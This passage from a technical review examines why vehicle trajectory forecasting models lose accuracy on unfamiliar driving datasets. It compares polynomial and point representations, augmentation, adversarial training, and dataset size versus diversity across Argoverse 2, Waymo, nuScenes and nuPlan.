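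These fitting errors are small compared with forecasting errors. On the official Argoverse 2 test, over six seconds, the best EP version in the thesis has a minADE of 0.801 metres, compared with 0.727 for Forecast-MAE without its pretraining and 0.643 for QCNet. The 16-centimetre gap to QCNet is too wide to be explained mostly by the stiffness of the curves. EP's small size is a more likely reason, since it has about 345,000 parameters, compared with 1.9 million for Forecast-MAE and 7.6 million for QCNet. The gap is smaller for the most probable path alone, where EP's final error is only 6% above QCNet's.

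### Learning from the rest of the traffic

The Argoverse 2 benchmark scores the forecast for one road user per scene, called the focal agent. A model can train on the focal agent alone or on the surrounding traffic as well. Yao calls the second option augmentation because it draws more training examples from the same recordings.

Forecast-MAE describes the scene from the focal agent's position and predicts six paths for the focal agent but only one for every other road user. QCNet gives each road user its own coordinate frame and six predicted paths, and it weights all errors equally. EP has three versions: EP-F treats the other road users as Forecast-MAE does, EP-Q treats them as QCNet does, and EP-noAug trains on the focal agent alone. The team also retrained Forecast-MAE and QCNet on focal agents alone, which separates the effect of their training method from that of the rest of their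 design.

To make the two datasets comparable, the team gave every model five seconds of past movement and scored its predictions for the next 4.1 seconds. It kept only the map features found in both datasets and one fully visible focal agent per scene. The table shows the average error in metres of the most probable path (minADE with K = 1) for models trained on Argoverse 2.

| Model | Format | Other road users in training | Error on Argoverse 2 | Error on Waymo | Rise |
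|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet-noAug | Points | Ignored | 0.998 | 1.631 | 0.633 (63%) |
| QCNet | Points | Equal | 0.902 | 1.315 | 0.413 (46%) |
| Forecast-MAE-noAug | Points | Ignored | 1.072 | 1.741 | 0.669 (62%) |
| Forecast-MAE | Points | Unequal | 0.989 | 1.744 | 0.755 (76%) |
| EP-noAug | Polynomials | Ignored | 1.101 | 1.361 | 0.260 (24%) |
| EP-F | Polynomials | Unequal | 1.082 | 1.316 | 0.234 (22%) |
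| EP-Q | Polynomials | Equal | 1.161 | 1.139 | −0.022 (−2%) |

When trained on focal agents alone, QCNet and Forecast-MAE degrade by almost the same amount, despite their different designs and a fourfold difference in size. With their usual training, Forecast-MAE degrades nearly twice as much as QCNet. QCNet's advantage therefore comes mostly from training on all agents equally, though comparing only the complete models would make it look like a result of the architecture.

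The polynomial models degrade far less than the others, and equal treatment helps EP as well. But EP-Q also gives each road user its own coordinate frame instead of using one shared frame, and it trains for half as many epochs as the other EP versions. QCNet is a cleaner test of equal treatment because only the training objective changes, and equal treatment removes about a third of its rise.

EP-Q is the most robust model in this table by every measure, but QCNet is more accurate on Waymo when each model may predict six paths. Its average error is 0.516 metres against EP-Q's 0.530, and its final error is 1.016 metres against 1.150. A planner that uses several possible paths would do slightly better with QCNet, even though QCNet loses more accuracy between the datasets.

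### The reverse direction

After this trimming, Waymo has 472,235 training scenes and Argoverse 2 has 199,908. Yao and colleagues therefore expected models trained on Waymo to transfer better, but most transferred worse. The next table uses the updated results from the thesis, again for the most probable path.

| Model | Error on Waymo | Error on Argoverse 2 | Rise | Rise in the opposite direction |
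|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.823 | 1.659 | 0.836 (102%) | 0.413 |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.889 | 1.614 | 0.725 (82%) | 0.755 |
| EP-F | 0.826 | 1.524 | 0.698 (85%) | 0.234 |
| EP-Q | 0.821 | 1.464 | 0.643 (78%) | −0.022 |

EP-Q still has the lowest error on the unfamiliar dataset, now with six predicted paths as well as one. But its lead in robustness has shrunk, and EP-F has come to degrade about as much as Forecast-MAE.

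The team had to simplify QCNet's training input because Waymo's detailed maps made the model run out of memory on a computing cluster with 192 gigabytes. In January 2025 it received only the 50 road users and 80 map elements nearest to the recording vehicle, which may be far from the focal agent. The thesis raised the limit to 150 map elements, the same as EP's, and chose them around the focal agent. The rise in QCNet's six-path minADE fell only from 0.351 to 0.330 metres.

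The richer input also weakens one of the January conclusions. Equal treatment had not helped QCNet in this direction, and Yao and colleagues attributed this to the missing detail. With more detail restored, the version trained on focal agents alone still degraded about as little (0.325 metres), so the missing detail was probably not the cause.

### Why training on Waymo did not help

Much of the reversal comes from the way the studies measure degradation. They compare one trained model on two test sets, so the result depends on which test set is harder. EP-Q's error falls on the new dataset, which should happen only if that test is easier for it. The table instead holds the test set fixed and compares a model trained on the same dataset with one trained on the other, using the same errors as before.

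| Model | Tested on Waymo: extra error from training on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Argoverse 2: extra error from training on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.492 m | 0.757 m |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.855 m | 0.625 m |
| EP-F | 0.490 m | 0.442 m |
| EP-Q | 0.318 m | 0.303 m |

EP-Q's error is about 0.3 metres higher when it trains on the other dataset instead of the one it is tested on, whichever dataset that is. Only QCNet, the model with the reduced input, has a clearly larger penalty when it trains on Waymo. The jump from −0.022 to +0.643 metres is therefore mainly because the Argoverse 2 test is harder for EP-Q, and is weak evidence that Waymo training made it less robust. Disappointingly, training on more than twice as many scenes barely reduced EP-Q's penalty.

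Yao and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference between the datasets. One is that their trimming made the Waymo task easier. Waymo's creators favoured road users who turn or change speed. In the original task, a model is given 1.1 seconds of history and must forecast the turn. With five seconds of history, the turn has often already happened when the forecast begins, so a model trained on these scenes is trained to forecast fewer difficult manoeuvres.

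To test this idea, the team compared how far each focal agent travelled in 4.1 seconds with how far a car would travel if it kept its speed and direction. Movements that started after five seconds were closer to constant velocity than those that started after 1.1 seconds. This confirms that the trimming made Waymo easier, but the team did not run the same measurement on Argoverse 2, so the result doesn't show which trimmed dataset is harder.

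The other reason is noise in vehicle positions, whose constant part the thesis estimates at 1.7 centimetres for Waymo and 4.4 for Argoverse 2. Yao and colleagues suggest that polynomials and equal treatment help most when a model is trained on noisy tracks and tested on clean ones, and help little in the opposite case. A model trained on noisy points can memorise the noise. Polynomials prevent this, but clean training data contain less noise to memorise. This explanation is incomplete, because a format that filters noise should also protect a model trained on clean tracks when it is tested on noisier ones.

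The thesis adds that every model kept the training settings its developers had tuned for Argoverse 2, which may work poorly on Waymo. It proposes adding known amounts of noise to the tracks as a controlled test, but leaves that test and a full search for better settings to future work.

The two directions also differ in the length of the forecasts used in training, which Yao's list omits. Models trained on Argoverse 2 learned to forecast six seconds, while those trained on Waymo learned only 4.1, because the Waymo recordings end there. The tests score 4.1 seconds in both cases. Training for the longer forecast may have made the Argoverse models less accurate on Argoverse 2 itself, which would make the rise in their error on Waymo look smaller.

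The trimming also limits what we can learn from the experiment about dataset size. Waymo began with about ten times as many training trajectories as Argoverse 2, but with one focal agent per scene it had 2.4 times as many. Waymo is also more varied by some measures, and the trimming may have removed some of that variety.

### Is it the format or the size?

EP is less than a fifth the size of Forecast-MAE, so its robustness could come from having too little capacity to memorise a dataset. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations* (2024) tested this by shrinking Forecast-MAE to 313,000 parameters and QCNet to 413,000, and reports that EP remained more robust than both.

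The shrunken QCNet also had higher six-path errors on Waymo than EP, although the full QCNet had lower errors than EP-Q. Cutting parameters evidently did not make QCNet better at unfamiliar scenes. The test is imperfect because the team kept the larger networks' training settings, and a network cut to a fraction of its intended size may simply perform badly.

The thesis makes a cleaner comparison using EP-Diffuser, a larger model that forecasts all road users together. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and removes noise in steps until a plausible scene remains. Yao also built Seq-Diffuser, a version that uses points instead of polynomials, with minor changes to fit the longer inputs, and trained both models on Argoverse 2 with identical settings. The table gives the average error in metres for the best of 32 generated scenes, on a random fifth of the validation scenes.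 It also includes OptTrajDiff, an existing diffusion model that uses points and contains a QCNet.

| Model | Format | Error on Argoverse 2 | Error on Waymo | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Diffuser | Points | 0.155 | 0.458 | 0.303 |
| EP-Diffuser | Polynomials | 0.188 | 0.348 | 0.160 |
| OptTrajDiff | Points | 0.152 | 0.310 | 0.158 |

Switching from points to polynomials increased error by 3 centimetres on the training dataset but almost halved the rise in error on Waymo. This is the best evidence in Yao's work that the format itself matters. However, OptTrajDiff, which has 12.5 million parameters to EP-Diffuser's 3 million, degraded by the same amount as EP-Diffuser and was more accurate on both datasets. On the 500 hardest scenes from each dataset, EP-Diffuser did degrade less, with error rising by 0.107 metres against 0.146 for OptTrajDiff.

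Two details make the case for polynomials look stronger than it is. Yao ran this comparison only by training on Argoverse 2 and testing on Waymo, and chose that direction partly because it had shown the benefits of polynomials more clearly. The Kalman filter that prepares EP's past tracks also starts from statistics that Yao estimated separately for each dataset, so EP received some information about Waymo before the test, while the models that read points did not. This is realistic, because a car maker would know the noise of its own sensors, but part of the gain may come from this calibration.

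The studies also do not separate the effect of polynomial tracks from that of polynomial maps. Testing a version of EP with polynomial tracks but ordinary lane points would show whether the model benefits from smoother tracks or from a uniform representation of roads.

### Altering the training scenes

Augmentation can also mean changing the recorded scenes. Roelofs and colleagues, who measured how forecasts change when irrelevant road users are removed, retrained the version of MultiPath++ that forecasts every road user, randomly deleting road users from its training scenes. For one model, they deleted from all the road users that the Waymo benchmark does not ask the model to forecast, and for another, from only the stationary ones. They deleted each eligible road user with a probability of 10%, which had worked better than 50% or 80%.

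| Deleted during training | Ordinary minADE | Average change after the test deletion | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.900 m | 0.226 m | 25.1% |
| Any unscored road user | 0.948 m | 0.209 m | 22.0% |
| Stationary unscored road users | 0.819 m | 0.183 m | 22.3% |

Deleting parked cars made the forecasts steadier and more accurate. Deleting road users at random also made them steadier, but it made them less accurate, probably because some of those deleted had influenced the traffic, so the recorded path no longer matched the altered scene. The relative change is almost the same for both methods, so the smaller change in metres after deleting parked cars partly reflects better accuracy on unaltered scenes.

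The team then used the human labels to delete only irrelevant road users. Adding about 30,000 labelled scenes to the training set reduced a MultiPath++ model's average change from 0.150 to 0.138 metres and its relative change from 38.0% to 37.0%. The accurate labels helped little, perhaps because they covered only a small part of the training data.

Roelofs and colleagues attribute these gains partly to less overfitting. In their experiments, overfitted models, whose error on new scenes had begun to rise, also reacted more strongly to the deletions. But the training and the test both delete road users, so the models trained with deletions were trained on scenes similar to those in the test.

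In their 2024 experiments, Yao's team mirrored the training scenes of EP-F, so that every left turn also appeared as a right turn. The final error of the most probable path fell from 2.56 to 2.50 metres on Argoverse 2 but rose from 3.45 to 3.53 on Waymo. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the mirrored version also trained with larger batches. Still, mirroring an American street puts the traffic on the left, which neither dataset contains, so the extra variety may not have been useful.

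### Adversarial training

For adversarial attacks, the equivalent remedy is to attack the model while it trains. With the notation used for attacks above, and $\theta$ for the parameters of the network, adversarial training looks for

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in C} \; \text{error}\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\, Y\big)\Big].$$

At each training step, an attack searches for the change to the past track that most increases the current network's error. The step then updates the network's parameters to lower its error on the changed track, and the next step repeats the search on the updated network. These searches make training take much longer.

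Early work on attacks already considered such remedies. Zhang and colleagues explored augmentation alongside the smoothing that raised their error on unattacked data. In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) used a model of vehicle motion to keep the attacked tracks drivable. Their attacks raised prediction errors by more than 50%, and they used adversarial training to reduce the damage. Drivable attacks matter even more in training than in testing, because a network trained on impossible tracks may become less accurate on real ones.

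That loss of ordinary accuracy is the main objection to the method. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) tried to reduce it by adding varied, drivable tracks to the training data. For AgentFormer, a transformer-based predictor, performance under attack improved by 46%, while performance on ordinary scenes fell by only 3%. Still, Schumann and colleagues wrote in 2026 that researchers had barely explored systematic defences for motion predictors.

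These results show that the same architecture can become much more robust to attacks when trained on different examples. They are weaker evidence about robustness to distribution shift, because the attacks move a past track slightly within the training scenes and don't expose the network to new road layouts or local driving habits.

### A data explanation or a model explanation?

Augmentation could count as data because it changes what a network learns from, although it adds no newly recorded scenes. It may still increase the number of trajectories, since EP-noAug learns from one road user per scene, whereas EP-Q learns from up to 50. EP-Q's advantage would therefore count as an effect of dataset size only if size is measured in trajectories rather than scenes.

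Augmentation can be considered part of the model because the developer uses it to supply knowledge about driving that is missing from the recordings. A developer who deletes a parked car during training assumes that the car should not affect the forecast. An architecture can also contain this kind of assumption. GoRela's encoding of relative positions guarantees that rotating any scene leaves the forecast unchanged. Training an ordinary network on rotated scenes teaches it roughly the same rule, but the network may break the rule on scenes unlike those in training.

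Some forms of augmentation also depend on the architecture. QCNet and EP-Q need a separate coordinate frame for each road user to treat them all equally, so EP-Q's gain over EP-noAug comes partly from these frames and partly from the extra training examples.

The safest way to find causes is to treat augmentation as a separate factor and give every model the same version of it. Augmentation also can't replace every kind of new recording. Deleting parked cars from Phoenix recordings or mirroring the junctions, for example, will not show how drivers enter a German roundabout.

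## The same model trained on more, or more varied, data

To measure how new recordings affect robustness, a team can change only the training data and keep the model, training settings and input format fixed. Any difference in robustness then comes from the data or from chance. It is harder to separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of their variety, because a bigger dataset usually covers more streets and manoeuvres too. A team can vary the number while keeping the mix roughly the same by training on random fractions of one dataset, or vary the mix at a fixed number by training on equally many examples from different sources. Few teams have done either, and most have pooled whole datasets, which changes both the number and the mix.

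### More recordings of the same streets

Roelofs and colleagues used random fractions of the Waymo training set to train the version of MultiPath++ that forecasts every road user. They drew three samples for each fraction and averaged the results. They then deleted the irrelevant road users from the test scenes, as they had when comparing models.

| Share of the Waymo training set | Ordinary minADE | Average change after the deletion | Relative change |
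|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.222 m | 0.448 m | 37.0% |
| 20% | 1.039 m | 0.386 m | 37.2% |
| 50% | 0.947 m | 0.266 m | 28.0% |
| 80% | 0.901 m | 0.236 m | 26.2% |
| 100% | 0.900 m | 0.226 m | 25.1% |

The network became more robust with ten times as much data, which halved the change in metres and cut the relative change by 12 points. That 12-point drop is almost as large as the gap between the best and worst of the six models in the same study (25.1% and 37.5%), both of which are versions of MultiPath++. Among networks trained on everyone, as this one was, MultiPath++ and the SceneTransformer with separate forecasts differ by only 1.5 points, though the joint SceneTransformer is 9 points worse than MultiPath++. For this perturbation, the amount of data mattered at least as much as the choice among these architectures.

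The gain is uneven. Increasing the training data from 10% to 20% did not improve the relative change, and adding the last fifth did not improve ordinary accuracy. Roelofs and colleagues also found that lower ordinary error went with lower relative change as the amount of data varied, although they saw no such link when they compared different models.

Less overfitting would explain this, as it would with augmentation. The team deliberately trained one MultiPath++ model for a million steps, although its error on new scenes had started to rise after 210,000. In one scene, when the irrelevant road users were removed, the overtrained model forecast that the vehicle would slow down for no reason.

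However, a Waymo scene with some cars deleted still has Waymo's streets, sensors and drivers, so a network trained on such scenes can get better at ignoring parked cars without forecasting motion any better in a new city.

### Three models on three datasets

Feng and colleagues also changed the source of the data. They trained AutoBot, Wayformer and MTR on nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo separately, then on all three pooled, and tested every network on each dataset, scoring it by brier-minFDE. In their UniTraj framework, they kept only vehicles, with two seconds of past movement, six seconds of future movement, and map points half a metre apart within 100 metres.

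| Model | Trained on | Trajectories | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| MTR | Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| MTR | Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| MTR | All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |
| Wayformer | nuScenes | 32,000 | 3.06 | 4.68 | 7.16 |
| Wayformer | Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.69 | 2.38 | 4.80 |
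| Wayformer | Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.12 | 3.60 | 2.10 |
| Wayformer | All three | 2,012,000 | 2.32 | 2.12 | 2.09 |
| AutoBot | nuScenes | 32,000 | 3.36 | 4.48 | 6.89 |
| AutoBot | Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 4.35 | 2.51 | 4.43 |
| AutoBot | Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.73 | 3.23 | 2.47 |
| AutoBot | All three | 2,012,000 | 3.07 | 2.54 | 2.47 |

Every model does much worse on datasets it wasn't trained on. When tested on such datasets, all three models do best if trained on Waymo, followed by Argoverse 2 and then nuScenes. On nuScenes, the Wayformer trained on Waymo (3.12) nearly matches the one trained on nuScenes (3.06).

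Pooling datasets helps most when the dataset a model is tested on is small. It cut MTR's error on nuScenes by 21% and put the model first on the nuScenes leaderboard at the time. It changed almost nothing on Waymo, which is unsurprising because Waymo supplies nine-tenths of the pooled data. Feng and colleagues also trained AutoBot on 20% to 100% of the pooled data and found that its average error fell steadily as the amount of data increased.

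These pooled results measure accuracy on familiar data, though. The pool contains recordings from the source of each test set, so no network in those rows faces a distribution shift. Measuring robustness would require training on two of the datasets and testing on the third, which Feng and colleagues did not do.

### What makes Waymo more varied

Feng and colleagues credit Waymo's good transfer to both its size and its variety. One of their two measures of variety is the mix of manoeuvres, which they sort into eight types such as stationary, straight, left turn and right U-turn. Straight driving makes up 54% to 68% of each dataset, but the share of left and right turns is about twice as high in Waymo as in the other two.

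The other is *Kalman difficulty*. A linear Kalman filter estimates a car's position and speed from its past track and then simply extends that movement into the future. The difficulty of an example is the distance between where the filter puts the car after $T$ steps and where it really was:

$$d = \lVert \hat{y}^{\text{filter}}_T - y_T \rVert .$$

If a car waits at a red light and then drives 40 metres, the filter predicts that it will stay there, so the difficulty is 40 metres. About 24% of Waymo's trajectories have a difficulty below 10 metres, compared with 42% in nuScenes and 46% in Argoverse 2.

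This measures how hard the examples are more than how much they differ from one another, so ten thousand nearly identical U-turns would score very high. The score also depends on how much history the model receives. That may partly explain why training on Waymo data lost its advantage in Yao's study, where the models received five seconds of history instead of two.

Still, the gains from pooling went mostly to the manoeuvres that nuScenes lacks. The table shows MTR's error on nuScenes by type of manoeuvre.

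| Manoeuvre | Trained on nuScenes | Trained on all three | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 2.15 | 2.23 | +4% |
| Straight | 2.58 | 2.31 | −10% |
| Right turn | 4.82 | 3.53 | −27% |
| Left turn | 4.85 | 2.82 | −42% |
| Left U-turn | 5.17 | 2.10 | −59% |
| Right U-turn | 8.13 | 2.98 | −63% |

Feng and colleagues write that the pooled network did better on every type, but it was slightly worse on stationary cars. When examples are grouped by Kalman difficulty, the error fell by 18% on those below 30 metres and by 34% on those between 30 and 50 metres. It barely changed on the hardest examples, those above 50 metres (4.25 to 4.20).

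The manoeuvre results could be due to the pool's variety or its size. The pool has a larger share of left turns than nuScenes and far more of them in total, and a network could benefit from either.

### Thirty thousand examples from each

To control for dataset size, Feng and colleagues drew 30,000 random examples from each dataset and trained AutoBot again. In the table, the number before each arrow is from training on these samples, and the number after it is from training on the full datasets.

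| AutoBot trained on | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes (30,000 → 32,000) | 3.38 → 3.36 | 4.48 → 4.48 | 6.88 → 6.89 |
| Argoverse 2 (30,000 → 180,000) | 4.67 → 4.35 | 2.90 → 2.51 | 5.07 → 4.43 |
| Waymo (30,000 → 1,800,000) | 4.42 → 3.73 | 4.04 → 3.23 | 3.22 → 2.47 |
| All three | 3.25 → 3.07 | 2.80 → 2.54 | 3.13 → 2.47 |

They rank the training sets by the average of each row in the matched run, which gives 3.89 for Waymo, 4.21 for Argoverse 2 and 4.91 for nuScenes. These averages are a poor guide to transfer because each includes a test on the network's own dataset, and the Waymo-trained network is never tested on Waymo as unfamiliar data, which is the hardest test for the other two.

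Comparing results within a column, and excluding the model trained on that column's dataset, avoids both problems and leaves the order of the training datasets unchanged. On Argoverse 2, training on Waymo gives 4.04 and training on nuScenes gives 4.48 with the same number of examples (lower is better). On nuScenes, training on Waymo gives 4.42 and training on Argoverse 2 gives 4.67. On Waymo, training on Argoverse 2 gives 5.07 and training on nuScenes gives 6.88. Something about the source matters besides the number of examples.

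The number of training examples matters as well. Training on sixty times as much Waymo data lowers the error on Argoverse 2 from 4.04 to 3.23. On that test, the full gap between training on nuScenes and training on the larger Waymo set is 1.25. About a third of it (0.44) remains when the two training sets are the same size, and the rest comes from Waymo's extra examples. The gap at equal size is 40% of the full gap on the nuScenes test and 74% on the Waymo test. If every doubling of the Waymo data helped equally, switching from nuScenes to Waymo at the same size would lower the error on Argoverse 2 about as much as using nine times more Waymo data.

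However, more data did not shrink the *drop* in performance from familiar to unfamiliar driving. The next table shows each AutoBot's error on the other datasets minus its error on the dataset it was trained on.

| Trained on | Tested on | Rise with 30,000 examples | Rise with the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Argoverse 2 | 0.82 (25%) | 0.76 (31%) |
| Waymo | nuScenes | 1.20 (37%) | 1.26 (51%) |
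| Argoverse 2 | nuScenes | 1.77 (61%) | 1.84 (73%) |
| Argoverse 2 | Waymo | 2.17 (75%) | 1.92 (76%) |

Extra examples from the same source improved AutoBot's accuracy by about the same amount on its training dataset and on other datasets. Its absolute degradation stayed roughly constant and its relative degradation went up. This resembles the earlier result for image classifiers, where more data of the same kind did not improve effective robustness. It differs from the deletion test on Waymo, where more data reduced both measures. A larger sample of Waymo can remove a chance correlation between parked cars and turns, but it contains no examples of another company's maps and tracks.

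The "All three" row of the matched run probably doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of size. The network trained on all three datasets had errors 3% to 4% lower than the networks trained on the home dataset alone. Feng and colleagues do not give its total number of training examples, but they attribute the improvement to "adding more data", which suggests that it used all 30,000 examples from each source, or 90,000 in total. If it used only 10,000 from each, the result would be good evidence for variety, because the network would have done better with a third as many home examples. A network trained on 90,000 Waymo examples would have been a useful control.

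Some of these gaps may also be due to chance. Feng and colleagues report a single score for each cell. In another experiment in the same paper, AutoBot trained and tested on nuScenes scored 3.55 instead of 3.36, though the two runs should be nearly the same. The matched gap of 0.25 on the nuScenes test is only slightly larger than this difference of 0.19. The gaps of 0.44 and 1.81 are less likely to be due to chance.

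That other experiment tested the simplest form of the size explanation. The team generated 30,000 artificial traffic scenes in a simulator, trained AutoBot on them, and then continued training it on nuScenes. The final error was 3.56, no better than without the artificial scenes. When AutoBot was trained only on the artificial scenes, its error on nuScenes was 14.35.

### Removing repetitive examples

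A different way to separate number from variety is to throw data away selectively. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Are All Data Necessary?*, did this for a planner, using a million examples from the nuPlan dataset. They divided the area around the car into grid cells, counted how many points of the recorded paths fell into each, and computed the entropy of the counts,

$$H = -\sum_i \frac{N_i}{N} \log \frac{N_i}{N},$$

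where $N_i$ is the number of points in cell $i$ and $N$ the total. $H$ is zero if every path stays in the same cell and largest if the points are spread evenly. Their algorithm starts with a small random subset, takes a batch of new examples, keeps those that would raise $H$ most, and repeats until it has gone through the data.

Dropping 40% of the examples this way barely changed the planner's driving score (84.2 before, 84.5 after), but dropping 50% lowered it to 79.1. Dropping the same number at random gave worse results at every level. With 30% to 50% of the data removed, the selected sets were 5% to 10% better than the random sets on measures such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Both sets in each comparison have the same number of examples, so the comparison isolates the effect of variety fairly well.

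This effect is on ordinary performance, though, because the test scenes also come from nuPlan. Liu and colleagues had also cut the planner from 4.1 million to 300,000 parameters. A network that small may run out of capacity early, which would make the discarded examples look more redundant than they are for a full-sized model.

### New cities in the same dataset

Datasets differ partly because companies use different sensors, labelling and maps. To exclude most of these differences, Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on 10,000 examples from one nuPlan city at a time and tested it in the others.

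| Trained in | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

Even when the number of examples and the recording company are fixed, changing the city raises the error by 0.5 to 2.5. The network trained on Singapore data has the worst average error, which Feng and colleagues say is expected because cars there drive on the left.

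The table only partly supports the explanation based on driving side. In Boston, the Pittsburgh-trained network does far better than the Singapore-trained one. But the Boston-trained network does worse in Pittsburgh (4.1), where people drive on the same side as in Boston, than in Singapore (3.4), so its failure in Pittsburgh must have another cause, perhaps the city's road layout.

The evidence on left-hand traffic is also mixed for systems that drive the car. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) shows a policy trained in Singapore that keeps to the left in Boston and collides head-on after 3.6 seconds. In *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026), fine-tuning a planner on three American cities reduced its average sideways error in Singapore from 8.64 to 5.60 metres without any Singapore data, so part of what it learned carried over. In *TerraZero* (2026), a policy trained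 only on maps of the American cities got a realism score of 0.747 in Singapore, against 0.748 for one whose training included Singapore. The first policy learned by driving against copies of itself in simulation instead of imitating recorded drivers, and it apparently learned to follow whatever lanes the map contains. Networks may learn to keep to one side from recordings of human drivers.

Forecasting error can rise on new streets even within one region. For *HetroD*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) used drones to record 17.5 hours of dense traffic at six places in Taiwan. When they tested models at places not used in training, MTR's error rose from 0.44 to 1.17 and Wayformer's from 0.75 to 1.53. When they trained on the morning rush hour and tested around midday, the errors hardly changed (0.42 and 0.76). These results agree with the diversity explanation, since they suggest that a new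 junction adds more than extra hours at a familiar one. But six places are few, and a developer with data from thousands of junctions might see a much smaller gap.

### Small models and large ones

The benefit of extra data also depends on the model. On nuScenes, pooling the three UniTraj datasets cut Wayformer's error by 24%, MTR's by 21% and AutoBot's by only 9%. On Argoverse 2, it cut Wayformer's error by 11% and MTR's by 4%, but raised AutoBot's by 1%. Feng and colleagues attribute this to AutoBot's small capacity.

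Capacity can't fully explain the gains, because Wayformer gained more than MTR with about a quarter of its parameters. Messaoud, Cord and Alahi (2025) added Forecast-MAE to the same benchmark in *Towards Generalizable Trajectory Prediction Using Dual-Level Representation Learning And Adaptive Prompting*. The published Forecast-MAE is hardly larger than AutoBot, yet pooling datasets cut its error on nuScenes by 17% without any pretraining.

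AutoBot is the least accurate of the three models on every dataset when they are trained and tested on the same one, but it has the lowest error in four of the six combinations of a training dataset and a different test dataset. It also has the lowest minADE and minFDE in those four. Some of its leads are tiny, such as 4.48 against MTR's 4.50 from nuScenes to Argoverse 2. The largest is from Waymo to Argoverse 2, where AutoBot scores 3.23 and the other two models score about 3.6. The two combinations where AutoBot does not lead are both tests on nuScenes, where it is weak even when trained on nuScenes.

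In ControlledShifts, by contrast, AutoBot was the least stable model. All the ControlledShifts scenes come from Waymo, so the shift is in the traffic and roads, whereas UniTraj's datasets also differ in track noise and in how the maps are drawn. A small network may learn fewer of these dataset-specific details, which would help it only in UniTraj. That is speculation, and Yao's team found some evidence against it when a smaller version of QCNet did no better on unfamiliar data than the original. AutoBot can reasonably be called robust or fragile, depending on the shift.

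### Results from 2025 and 2026

Messaoud and colleagues built a new model, PerReg+, on the UniTraj benchmark. The reported errors for the version without pretraining match those of UniTraj's Wayformer to the second decimal, for all three datasets and both kinds of training, so this version adds no independent evidence about pooling data.

Their pretraining result is more informative. During pretraining, the network fills in hidden parts of scenes, as Forecast-MAE does, and also learns to match the internal representation of a second copy that receives the complete scene. Trained on Waymo and tested on nuScenes, it scored 2.75 with pretraining and 3.12 without, while the same network trained directly on nuScenes without pretraining scored 3.06. So pretraining can help more than training on data from the test dataset, at least when that dataset is small. However, the team pretrains on all three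 datasets in some of its experiments, and if it did so here, nuScenes was not entirely new to the network. Pretraining also hardly helped Forecast-MAE on the same test (3.30 to 3.28).

*MAVEN-T* (2026) also pools training data, and reports that joint training on three datasets cut its predictor's worst cross-dataset degradation to 12.3%. It presents this as support for its method of compressing a large network into a small one. But joint training changed the data, so none of the three datasets was unfamiliar to the resulting network. *Interaction-Merged Motion Planning* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), which studies robots moving among pedestrians, warns that simple pooling can also fail, because one dataset may dominate the training or overwrite what the network learned from another.

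Feng and colleagues measured this overwriting by training AutoBot on 30,000 Waymo examples and then fine-tuning it on Argoverse 2. Its error fell by 0.92 on Argoverse 2 but rose by 0.52 on Waymo. When they trained it on Argoverse 2 first and then fine-tuned it on Waymo, its error fell by 2.06 on Waymo but rose by 0.98 on Argoverse 2.

*Beyond Features* (Demmler, Häringer and colleagues, 2025) compares training on a small, varied dataset with training on a large one. The team recorded 90,000 scenarios around Stuttgart and Sunnyvale in the Argoverse 2 format, and trained QCNet separately on their dataset and on Argoverse 2.

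| QCNet trained on | Tested on the German–US set | Tested on Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| German–US set (90,000 scenarios) | 1.29 | 1.54 |
| Argoverse 2 (250,000 scenarios) | 1.99 | 1.22 |
| Argoverse 2, then the German–US set | 1.31 | 1.43 |

When tested on Argoverse 2, a model trained on the smaller dataset has a brier-minFDE 0.32 higher than one trained on Argoverse 2 itself. When the two datasets are swapped, the gap is 0.70. Demmler and colleagues attribute this to the variety of their smaller dataset, which includes country roads, roundabouts and motorways at speeds of up to 150 km/h. Argoverse 2 concentrates on city centres, with a top speed of around 70 km/h.

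By the measures Wilson's team used, Argoverse 2 is the more varied dataset, since the German–US set covers only two cities and 250 kilometres of distinct road. If variety explains the result, the variety of speeds and road types matters more than the number of cities. Another possible explanation is simply that errors grow with speed, so a network without motorway experience has more to lose on the German–US test than a network trained on the German–US set has on Argoverse 2.

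The third row shows overwriting again. After fine-tuning on the German–US set, the network kept only about a third of the advantage that training on Argoverse 2 had given it there.

Demmler and colleagues also trained on each region separately. The Stuttgart-trained network had a lower error than the Sunnyvale-trained one even in Sunnyvale (1.30 against 1.35), and training on both regions lowered it further (1.17). They conclude that data from a second country helps even in the first. But the Stuttgart part is larger, and combining the two adds more examples as well as a second country. In Stuttgart, where local data were already plentiful, adding the Sunnyvale data lowered the error only from 1.34 to 1.32.

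*Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its title. The study trains the same architecture on either about 63,000 nuPlan scenarios from four cities or about 200,000 Argoverse 2 scenarios, which it says come from Miami and Austin. But Argoverse 2 covers six cities, more than the nuPlan set that the study treats as more diverse. Unlike the errors above, the study's score measures how "surprised" a network is by new scenes, meaning how far its prediction misses, and doesn't give the distance in metres between a forecast and the path a driver took.

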